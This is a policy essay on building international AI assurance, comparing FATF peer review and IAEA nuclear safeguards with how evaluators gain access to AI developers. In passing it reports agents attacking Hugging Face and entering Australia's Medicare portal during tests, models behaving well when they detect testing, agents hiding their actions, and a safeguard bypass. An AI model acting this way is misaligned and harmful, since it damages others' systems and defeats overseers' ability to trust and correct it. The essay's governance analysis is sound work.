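AI has no comparable body of standards. Aviation regulators built theirs over decades, often after investigating crashes. The threat of exclusion would also worry the United States less than it worried Thailand, because most countries depend on American models. An audit of the authority can also miss a fault in a product it approved, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

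### Finance: peer review and a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. No treaty obliges a country to follow them, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to, and they review each other's compliance.

FATF's reviewers are officials from other governments, such as bank supervisors, prosecutors and police investigators. They first rate the laws of the country under review against FATF's 40 recommendations. Then they visit for about two weeks and question ministries, police and banks to find out whether the laws work. A country might have a strong law on confiscating criminal money but never have used it. FATF began to grade results separately in 2013 because countries had learned to pass laws that earned good ratings but had little effect.

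The reviewers cannot search an office or demand a file, and they don't need to, because the country has to demonstrate that its system works. A country that withholds its figures on prosecutions gets a poor grade.

All the members discuss the report before FATF publishes it. Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to correct them go on a public "grey list". FATF asks governments to take protective measures against countries on a much shorter "black list", currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Private banks do most of the enforcing, because a payment from a listed country means extra checks and more risk for them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a grey-listed country's capital inflows fall by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

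The reviews are feasible because reviewers can use laws, court cases and bank reports. Being put on the list harms a country because nearly every economy depends on foreign banks, though it harms large economies less. In 2016 reviewers rated the United States non-compliant on finding out who really owns a company, but its other grades were good enough to keep it off the list.

An AI body could adopt the same burden of proof, so that a developer that refused to show its test logs would fail to establish its claim. The list of countries would be harder to copy, because AI has no counterpart to the banks. A hospital might avoid a model from a listed country, but only if it had a good alternative.

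### Nuclear safeguards: counting material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the strongest inspection rights of the three bodies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check that none of it goes missing.

The agency defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The *detection time* is how quickly inspectors should notice if that much disappears. It depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, and is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

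Inspectors check the accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Suppose a plant starts the month with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 15 and ships 12. It should hold 43. If the inspectors measure 42.8, the missing 0.2 kilograms could easily be measurement error. If they measure 34, more than a significant quantity (8 kilograms) is missing. This check is less reliable at a very large plant. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the agency also uses cameras and seals.

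This system failed in Iraq because inspectors checked only what the country had declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found it all there. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not visited.

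In 1997 the agency's board therefore approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement that each state can make with it. A state with a protocol declares much more, including research, uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for tiny particles, which may show that somebody enriched uranium there years before. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, but no state has to accept one.

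If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. This process has had mixed results. North Korea refused an inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993, left the treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors could not prevent the test, but other governments had known for years that something was wrong.

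### What inspectors could count in AI

Nuclear inspection is feasible because a bomb needs a material that is rare, measurable and hard to make. AI has several possible equivalents.

Advanced AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material because they are physical objects, a few companies make them, and a training centre needs tens of thousands. But owning chips is not evidence of wrongdoing. The same chip can run a hospital's assistant by day and help train a dangerous model at night, and an inspector can't tell the difference by counting chips. Computation also leaves no physical residue to sample, only logs, which the operator controls.

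An international body can learn more about how chips were used by checking **training runs**. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals and found that most would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation. Officials can measure computation, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

An amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ calculations, could serve as a significant quantity and would imply a detection time. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so one chip would need about 2.9 million days to do that many. A data centre with 100,000 of them would finish in 29 days, so inspectors would have to check it about once a month, as they do with separated plutonium.

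The comparison becomes less accurate over time because the critical amount of plutonium depends on physics and does not change, while the computation needed for a given level of AI performance has been falling tenfold every two years. If that continues, the same data centre will need only three days to reach the same level two years from now. The thresholds in the treaty proposals already differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that officials revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. Experts also disagree about whether to count the computation that developers use after the main training run to refine a model or let it work longer on a problem.

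**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief or a rival state would want them. Keeping count of copies is useless, because anyone who has the weights can make more. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. But an inspector can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file. If the model used in a hospital has the same fingerprint as the model described in a laboratory's report, the two files are the same.

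**Test results** are the only candidate that bears directly on danger, but they depend on how well somebody ran the test. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but a model that answers them all may not be able to either. Righetti would start with an experiment that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and work backwards to a practical test. Other researchers would put the burden of proof on the developer, as FATF does with countries.

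None of these alone could play the role that plutonium plays in nuclear inspections, but an inspector could combine them. The amount of computation used would help the inspector decide which developers and models to examine more closely, fingerprints would tie a report to a particular model, and tests would give some evidence of what that model can do. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a similar approach, in which a network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a threshold of computation, along with the developer's information security and management. The institutes could halt development if the risk were unacceptable.

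International inspectors could miss undeclared AI activity, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. A secret data centre with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide because it would draw well over 100 megawatts. Undeclared activity inside a known data centre seems more likely, much like Iraq's nuclear work in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not visit. The developer may not know about the activity either. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were running in the company's own evaluation. Counting the chips that week would not have revealed the attack, because they were all in place.

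### What evaluators can see now

No international body has a right to inspect an AI developer. Several national and private evaluators have some access.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Who can refuse | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Models that developers provide, often before release | The developer | No legal penalty |
| The US testing centre, CAISI | Models of developers that have signed an agreement | The developer | No legal penalty |
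| European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market, including source code | The developer can challenge a request in court | A fine |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk assessors see | Anthropic, for certain kinds of information | METR can object in public |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Agreed models, data and code, for agreed questions | OpenAI, on several grounds | Apollo Research, at least, can publicly explain the limits |

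The British and American institutes test models at the developers' invitation. The first US agreements, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, cover models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) explains that these agreements are not legally binding.

**The European Commission** has the firmest right to inspect models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It would normally start by asking the developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if there are signs of a serious risk across the EU, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code, but must give its reasons and a deadline. A developer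 that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

This goes beyond testing by invitation, because the Commission chooses the model and can fine the developer for refusing. But the power applies only to models on the EU market, so it is a weak tool against a danger that arises inside a California laboratory months before release. The Act's confidentiality rules also limit what the Commission can share, so a health ministry in Nairobi would learn little beyond what the Commission published.

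**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally. Much also depends on the company's procedures, and a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the summer's incidents support its case.

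Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have started, but on quite different terms.

Six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and internal access at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR may say publicly if it disagrees. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

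OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and Goodfire is analysing models during training. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

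Many researchers think this falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not fulfil the pledge.

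A narrow scope can be enough to answer a precise question. Apollo studies whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and it gets the training results and unfinished model versions it needs. But an evaluator who may examine only agreed claims is unlikely to find a danger that nobody has thought of, and an employee is unlikely to report something awkward with the employer in the conversation.

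Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The inspectors are similarly placed, but a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and made the arrangements voluntarily. An international body could probably learn more from METR's methods than from its legal position.

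### When one government can end access

In 2026 the US government twice interrupted foreign access to American models.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend all access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. It understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

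Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, the weaknesses it had seen were minor, and other public models could find them too. The government's view is less well documented. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN, 2026) reported that the warning came from Amazon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable.

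The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable was unavailable to everyone for the whole period, but about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos a few days before the controls were lifted, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity.

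Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the order was justified. An independent assessor could have examined the evidence and given an opinion. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but no foreign body had a right to see the US government's evidence. A hospital in Lisbon that relied on Fable lost access overnight, regardless of whether Portugal's health ministry considered it safe.

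The order would have caused a more basic problem for an international agency, because the United States would have regarded most of its staff as foreign nationals. Inspectors halfway through an examination of Mythos would have had to stop, even in a secure room in San Francisco. An inspection treaty would need to explicitly exempt inspectors from export controls.

In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's institute. The request concerned access for testers, not customers. A British official confirmed Politico's story about it, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was not an order, Mint reported, but Anthropic appears to have followed it. An American official said the White House wanted to be sure the systems were secure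 before the companies shared them with partners.

In October the US government reversed course, and developers could again give Britain early access to their AI models without getting into trouble with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters report. The British minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit, and credited a recent summit with King Charles with helping ministers and technology executives to talk.

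So Britain regained its access through persuasion, helped by its institute's reputation and by the king. Kenya could not count on either kind of help. The episode also shows that a government can stop voluntary testing without passing a law or issuing an order, because the institute doing the testing has no right to the models.

### Secrets, security and what to do about them

Companies and governments have good reasons to limit access. A competitor could save a lot of money by learning how a developer trains its models. A hostile state could use stolen model weights. A detailed report on a model's ability to help with biological weapons might help someone build them. Inspections can also be a cover for spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

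Secret information is often the most relevant. Reuters' sources, quoted by NDTV, called this a main sticking point in the talks between companies and evaluators. A developer's training methods may be its most valuable secret, and may also explain why its agents hide what they do.

The Additional Protocol allows for *managed access*. A state can cover equipment, switch off screens or limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, but it must still let them answer the question they came with. AI developers can do something similar. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure environment on the company's premises, a procedure for disputes and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Evaluators can work on the company's computers without taking files away. This protects weights and code well but ideas less well, since evaluators remember what they have read and some will later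 work elsewhere.

Governments could reduce the remaining risk by vetting staff, as states do when they reject individual IAEA inspectors. But a government could use that right to exclude the most experienced inspectors, so an AI body would need to limit how often a state may object.

Limited disclosure is a compromise in which evaluators see nearly everything and the public sees less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators with deep access can publish evidence and conclusions even when the underlying information is dangerous or commercially sensitive.

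A METR report of November 2026 tested the idea. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff, in a project separate from the embedded team, and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details would show competitors how to speed up too. That is a good reason, but it came from a company that benefits from secrecy. A foreign government cannot see the redacted material, so it has to trust METR's judgement of it.

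An international body could improve on this by having a second team, which the company did not choose, read the full text and report whether the cuts changed the conclusion. It could also limit the grounds for withholding information, as OpenAI's agreement with Apollo already does, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The company may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because the information is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

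FATF's rule would be useful here too. If a developer withheld the evidence for a safety claim, even for a good reason, the body would report the claim as unproven. The developer could keep the evidence confidential, and the health ministry would know not to rely on the claim.

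## Whether a new agency is needed: the argument and the objections

Outside evaluators depend on permission from developers and their governments, but this alone does not show that the world needs a new agency. Supporters rarely set out their whole argument. It seems to rest on four premises:

1. Serious AI risks cross borders.
2. Governments cannot safely rely on assessments that come only from developers or from the developers' home governments.
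3. Existing bodies cannot fill the gap.
4. Governments could set up an agency in time, with enough consent for it to work.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8⁴).

### Risks that cross borders

The incidents of summer 2026 are the best evidence that a new agency is needed. An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal during a test. Australia had not bought the agent, and no Australian authority had any say over the test. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a worse case, in which agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

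The general statistics are weaker evidence than they look. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, cite the EU's cyber security agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, of which only 322, about 3%, affected several member states. That figure understates the share that crosses borders, because an attack on a single country can still come from abroad. But the agency counted all cyber incidents, whether or not they involved AI. Zeng and colleagues also report that AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Those figures come from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, so they partly reflect growing press interest.

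Many of the harms AI causes are domestic, and they vary widely. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil distinguishes autonomous weapons, facial recognition surveillance, and unequal access to the technology, and argues that each needs its own policies and institutions. A laboratory that measures hacking ability cannot help people whose government tracks them with cameras.

Supporters can accept this, because their premise is only that some serious risks cross borders. But accepting it limits what they can ask for. If a bank uses a foreign model that discriminates against some of its customers, for example, the national authorities can deal with the bank, and an international agency would have little reason to get involved.

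### Relying on the developer and its government

Participants at the policy meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised complained that outsiders see little of how the leading laboratories limit risks internally, beyond safety frameworks and model cards (the summaries developers publish with new models).

The home government may see more, but it also has a stake in the outcome. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in AI talks with China. In November 2026 he said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An official with this view might judge an American model fairly, but a foreign health ministry would have good reason to want a second opinion, as it would if Chinese officials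 vouched for a Chinese model.

One could object to a new agency on the grounds that developers and their governments know the most about a model and have the most to lose if it fails. A company whose agent shuts down a hospital faces lawsuits and loses customers. Small countries also accept foreign approvals of medicines without much trouble. But the large medicines regulators can legally require trial data, and they publish the reasons for their decisions. The US government has no comparable power over frontier models.

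So the premise is sound, but it shows only that the ministry needs an independent assessor. Britain's institute, METR or an accredited private firm could fill that role. An international body has an advantage when the ministry distrusts the assessor's government, or when another government can cut the assessor off, as Washington briefly did with Britain. Washington could cut off an international agency too, but doing so would offend every member state.

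### What existing bodies leave undone

Nabil wrote soon after the UN set up its first advisory body on AI in October 2023, when several leaders were calling for a global agency. He wanted the UN to work through its existing institutions. The ITU would do more on technical standards, and other UN agencies would help developing countries assess risks and offer them voluntary frameworks to adapt.

He thought a broad agency would fail because its members would not agree on its purpose. The American, Russian and Chinese governments all tend to see the spread of nuclear weapons as harmful, but experts still dispute how serious the long-term risks of AI are. Governments struggle to agree even on narrower subjects. In 2023, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and eight, including China, abstained.

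Zeng and colleagues think the problem is that responsibility is scattered. Their report, mainly from Chinese institutes but with a co-leader at Cambridge, calls for a UN-centred system with clear responsibilities. Suppose an agent built on a foreign model locks up the computers of a hospital in Mombasa. The Network's members know how to test such models, the UN Panel could write a brief, the ITU could work on a security standard, and the OECD could record the incident. But none of them has a duty to examine the model and tell the Kenyan health ministry whether to switch it off.

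Nabil could answer that governments should give this duty to an existing body. But he mainly objects to an agency "without a specific mandate", so part of his criticism would not apply to an agency that dealt only with assurance. He also accepts that some problems may eventually require new institutions.

His doubts about nuclear-style inspection are harder to answer. Data, algorithms and trained people are much easier to obtain than uranium or plutonium, and companies do most AI work. For now only a few companies build frontier models, so inspectors would have few places to visit. That number will grow if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling.

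Existing bodies have not filled the gap since Nabil wrote, but this is weak evidence that they could not, because governments have not given any of them the task or the money.

### Three alternatives to a new agency

| Alternative | What it could build on | Whom it could serve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger Network | Ten members, agreed guidance and joint tests | Its members, and others if it shares results | It has no power over developers and no duty to outsiders |
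| A club of willing states | The Call for Control's signatories, or the G7 and G20 | Mainly its members | It could turn into a political bloc |
| An office in an existing UN body | The host's staff, premises and wide membership | Every UN member state | It would start with little testing expertise |

Strengthening the Network would probably be the quickest option. Members could pay for a small permanent staff, test the same models regularly, and accept requests from countries that have no institute. The United States is already a member. But Kenya is the only developing country in it, and many governments may be reluctant to rely on a body in which they have no vote.

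A club could start with the governments that already agree. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wants the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 to take up the subject because he considers them more focused than the UN. Nabil similarly thinks that like-minded, technologically advanced countries might run a shared AI research centre better than the UN would.

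Kazakhstan's experience shows the risk of rival international groups. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. A month later it became a founder of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion article by Sytnik in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both groups could lose their place in Pax Silica. The warning is only a draft, but if safety clubs developed along the same lines, smaller countries would have to choose between them, and a test report from one club would carry little weight in the other.

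Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally prefer a new UN institution like the IAEA. Infocom reports that he left the form open so that other governments' reservations about the UN would not block the initiative. An office within the ITU, for example, could be set up without a founding treaty, but it would need specialists and would inherit the ITU's political disputes.

One participant in the meeting described by Tanner and colleagues compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players instead of adding another instrument. In this role, a small UN office could take a request from Nairobi, ask two or three national institutes to test the model, and send back their results. Somebody would then be responsible for answering the ministry, and the UN would not need its own laboratory. This arrangement looks more achievable than a full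 agency, though it would depend on the institutes' willingness to help and their access to the model.

### Time

AlgorithmWatch, which wants governments to enforce existing law now instead of negotiating for years, also warned against sham solutions that waste time, cash.ch reported.

The history of the IAEA partly supports the group's position. President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in December 1953, governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the statute took effect in July 1957. If an AI agency took as long, counting from the launch of the Call for Control, its statute would take effect in May 2030. By then, AI agents could complete software tasks between about 75 and 1,900 times as long as today's, if that length keeps doubling every four to seven months. The trend may well slow, but the founders would still have to design the agency for systems they had never seen.

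The IAEA also needed years to build up its inspections. It adopted its first safeguards system in 1961, and states without nuclear weapons did not have to accept checks on all their nuclear material until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

WAICO shows that governments can found an organisation much faster. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement a year later. But WAICO's members take on few obligations, and governments would probably negotiate much longer over an agency with the right to inspect laboratories.

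Enforcing existing law would be quicker and could produce evidence, since prosecutors and regulators can demand documents. But it works only for governments strong enough to act. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026), a policy brief for Partnership on AI, Dias notes that the EU has faced threats of tariffs over AI rules that apply to foreign companies. Most developing countries could not withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid, so they might pass a good law and then be afraid to enforce it.

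Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate. AlgorithmWatch's objection is strongest if governments use the negotiations as an excuse not to enforce those laws.

### Consent from Washington and Beijing

The American government accepts some outside checks on developers, including audits, but not a foreign authority. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI. A company auditor under the accord might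 find the same problems as an international inspector, but would have no duty to report them to foreign governments.

China presents itself as a supporter of global governance and is building its own organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the original signatories. By August the agreement had 38 signatories, none from the G7 or the EU. China was the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, and Russia has also accepted it.

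The organisation's legal status is unclear. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement. Many signatories also had not finished ratifying when Sytnik wrote.

WAICO's charter does not equip it to judge models, and an assessor with its rules would struggle to prove its independence. Sytnik explains that each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and has no permanent independent body of scientific experts, though it intends to help align technical standards. It can accept money from companies and individuals, and the agreement does not limit how much one donor may give.

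Some participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised dismissed WAICO as more an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO can influence how countries use AI without any formal authority. Both could be right, because an organisation that offers training and technology can gain influence without checking anything.

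Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, which carries a statement by China's commerce ministry, reports that the United States and China held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, led by Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to meet again by the end of November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" and Beijing writes "AI".

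The Straits Times reported that Bessent expected the next exchange to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be directly relevant to assurance, because each country would learn how the other tests. Neither country would have to share results or accept the other's judgement.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Officials had scheduled the next formal AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place or what it produced.

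Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in America's lead. If Chan is right, the talks might become harder as China catches up, even though they would matter more then.

Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, thinks governments could agree on a treaty if it left out everything that divides them. Her proposed treaty organisation would deal only with global catastrophes, such as an autonomous AI that escapes control, and would not mention human rights or jobs. It would watch for signs of dangerous development, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises. Xi gave this idea some support in Shenzhen when he told Trump that their countries should keep AI under human control,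 according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

But a government can agree that a danger exists and still refuse to let anyone inspect its companies. Bayer argues that international bodies work well only if they control something their members need, as the International Monetary Fund controls loans. She would create this kind of control by law. Advanced models would need a licensed connection to other programs and networks, and a developer that broke the rules could lose it. The United States and China would still have to agree to this requirement first.

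### An agency without the two powers

Other governments could still found an agency, and it could do some useful work by accrediting assessors, collecting incident reports from victims, and testing AI systems installed in its members' hospitals.

The agency could also examine open-weight models without asking the developer. Many of these are Chinese, so it might learn more about Chinese models than American ones, even if neither country joined. However, participants in the Brookings meeting observed that commercial pressure is making Chinese developers more cautious about openness.

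The agency would have to buy access to closed models like any other customer. Dias cites a Stanford project that ran 30 models through 42 test scenarios. Access to the closed models cost about $38,000, and the open ones used about 19,500 hours of processor time. A group of middle-income countries could afford that, although testing AI agents for dangerous abilities takes much more work than running such a benchmark.

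With only a customer's access, the agency could not switch off a model's safeguards, examine its training or see it before release, and the company could close its account. Without the United States and China, an agency could give fairly good assurance about installed systems and some about released models, but very little about how developers work or how well American and Chinese authorities supervise them.

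### The assurance divide

Rich countries have developed most of the methods, skills and institutions for checking AI, which leaves many risks in poorer countries unexamined. Dias calls this the "assurance divide". The brief draws partly on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

Many countries lack assessors and the money to train them. Dias gives 2025 budgets of $82 million for the American institute and $65 million for the British one, compared with initial allocations of about $7 million in Brazil and $2 million in India. The British budget is nearly a dollar per person, while the Indian allocation is about a seventh of a cent. The budgets may not cover the same work, but that would not explain such a large gap.

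They also lack suitable test data. A widely used test for bias covers race, gender and religion but not caste, so evaluators in India had to rewrite the questions, translate them into seven languages and devise new measures before they could start. Privacy law can make this harder. A research organisation in Kenya had to use expensive techniques that keep data on local devices to comply with it, although removing names and other identifying details might have protected people equally well.

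Many countries also take no part in the forums where others write the rules for AI. In 2024 the UN looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside its own system. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

An agency open to every state would immediately give each one a seat, but this would help less than it seems to. As Sytnik says of WAICO, equal votes do not mean equal influence over how decisions are prepared. A government with one official for all digital policy, for example, can hardly prepare amendments to a technical standard.

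The agency could do more to provide test data. The Indian organisation Tattle brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and people affected by online abuse, who wrote about 1,000 test prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. An agency could pay for similar work in other languages and share the prompts with every institute.

A new agency might make the shortage of assessors worse. Skilled people already leave poorer countries for better pay, and an agency in Geneva would appeal to the few specialists in Nairobi. Dias found that staff at local firms often lack recognised credentials, so strict international qualifications could also drive those firms out of business. Regional laboratories with money for training would reduce both problems but make the agency more expensive.

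The hardest choice is what to test. In Southeast Asia fraud is among the most common AI risks, while Pacific island states worry about environmental damage and the use of indigenous data. Bayer's narrow treaty would cover none of this. A narrow mandate is easier for the big powers to accept, but it offers the least to countries that want help with problems they already have. Many of those countries would have little reason to pay for such an agency, or to defend it when a powerful member objected to its findings.

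### False comfort

An agency could also make people trust AI too much. Dias reports high levels of trust, and often over-reliance, in countries such as Malaysia, Morocco and Indonesia. Dias expects assurance to help people trust AI only when trust is warranted, but a seal of approval could have the opposite effect if people think it covers more than the agency tested.

Suppose hospitals are considering 100 AI assistants. Ten have a dangerous ability that the agency tests for. Ten others give wrong doses in Swahili, which the agency does not test for. A hospital's own trial catches half the faulty assistants of each kind, so without an agency ten of them reach patients. If the agency catches seven of the ten dangerous ones and the hospitals keep running their trials, only six or seven faulty assistants reach patients. But if the hospitals trust the agency's seal and stop their trials, three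 dangerous assistants and all ten with the language fault reach patients, for a total of 13 instead of the original ten.

The numbers are invented, but the old Common Criteria certificates had the same problem, since only an expert could tell what the laboratory had checked. Companies would have a strong incentive to advertise the agency's name without the details.

Better tests would not solve this, because no agency can test every use in every language. An agency could instead publish a short report, rather than issue a general seal, stating which version, languages and abilities it tested and what it left out. It could also require developers to print the omissions wherever they advertise the result. The ministry would still need someone to read the report and check whether it covers the hospital's use.
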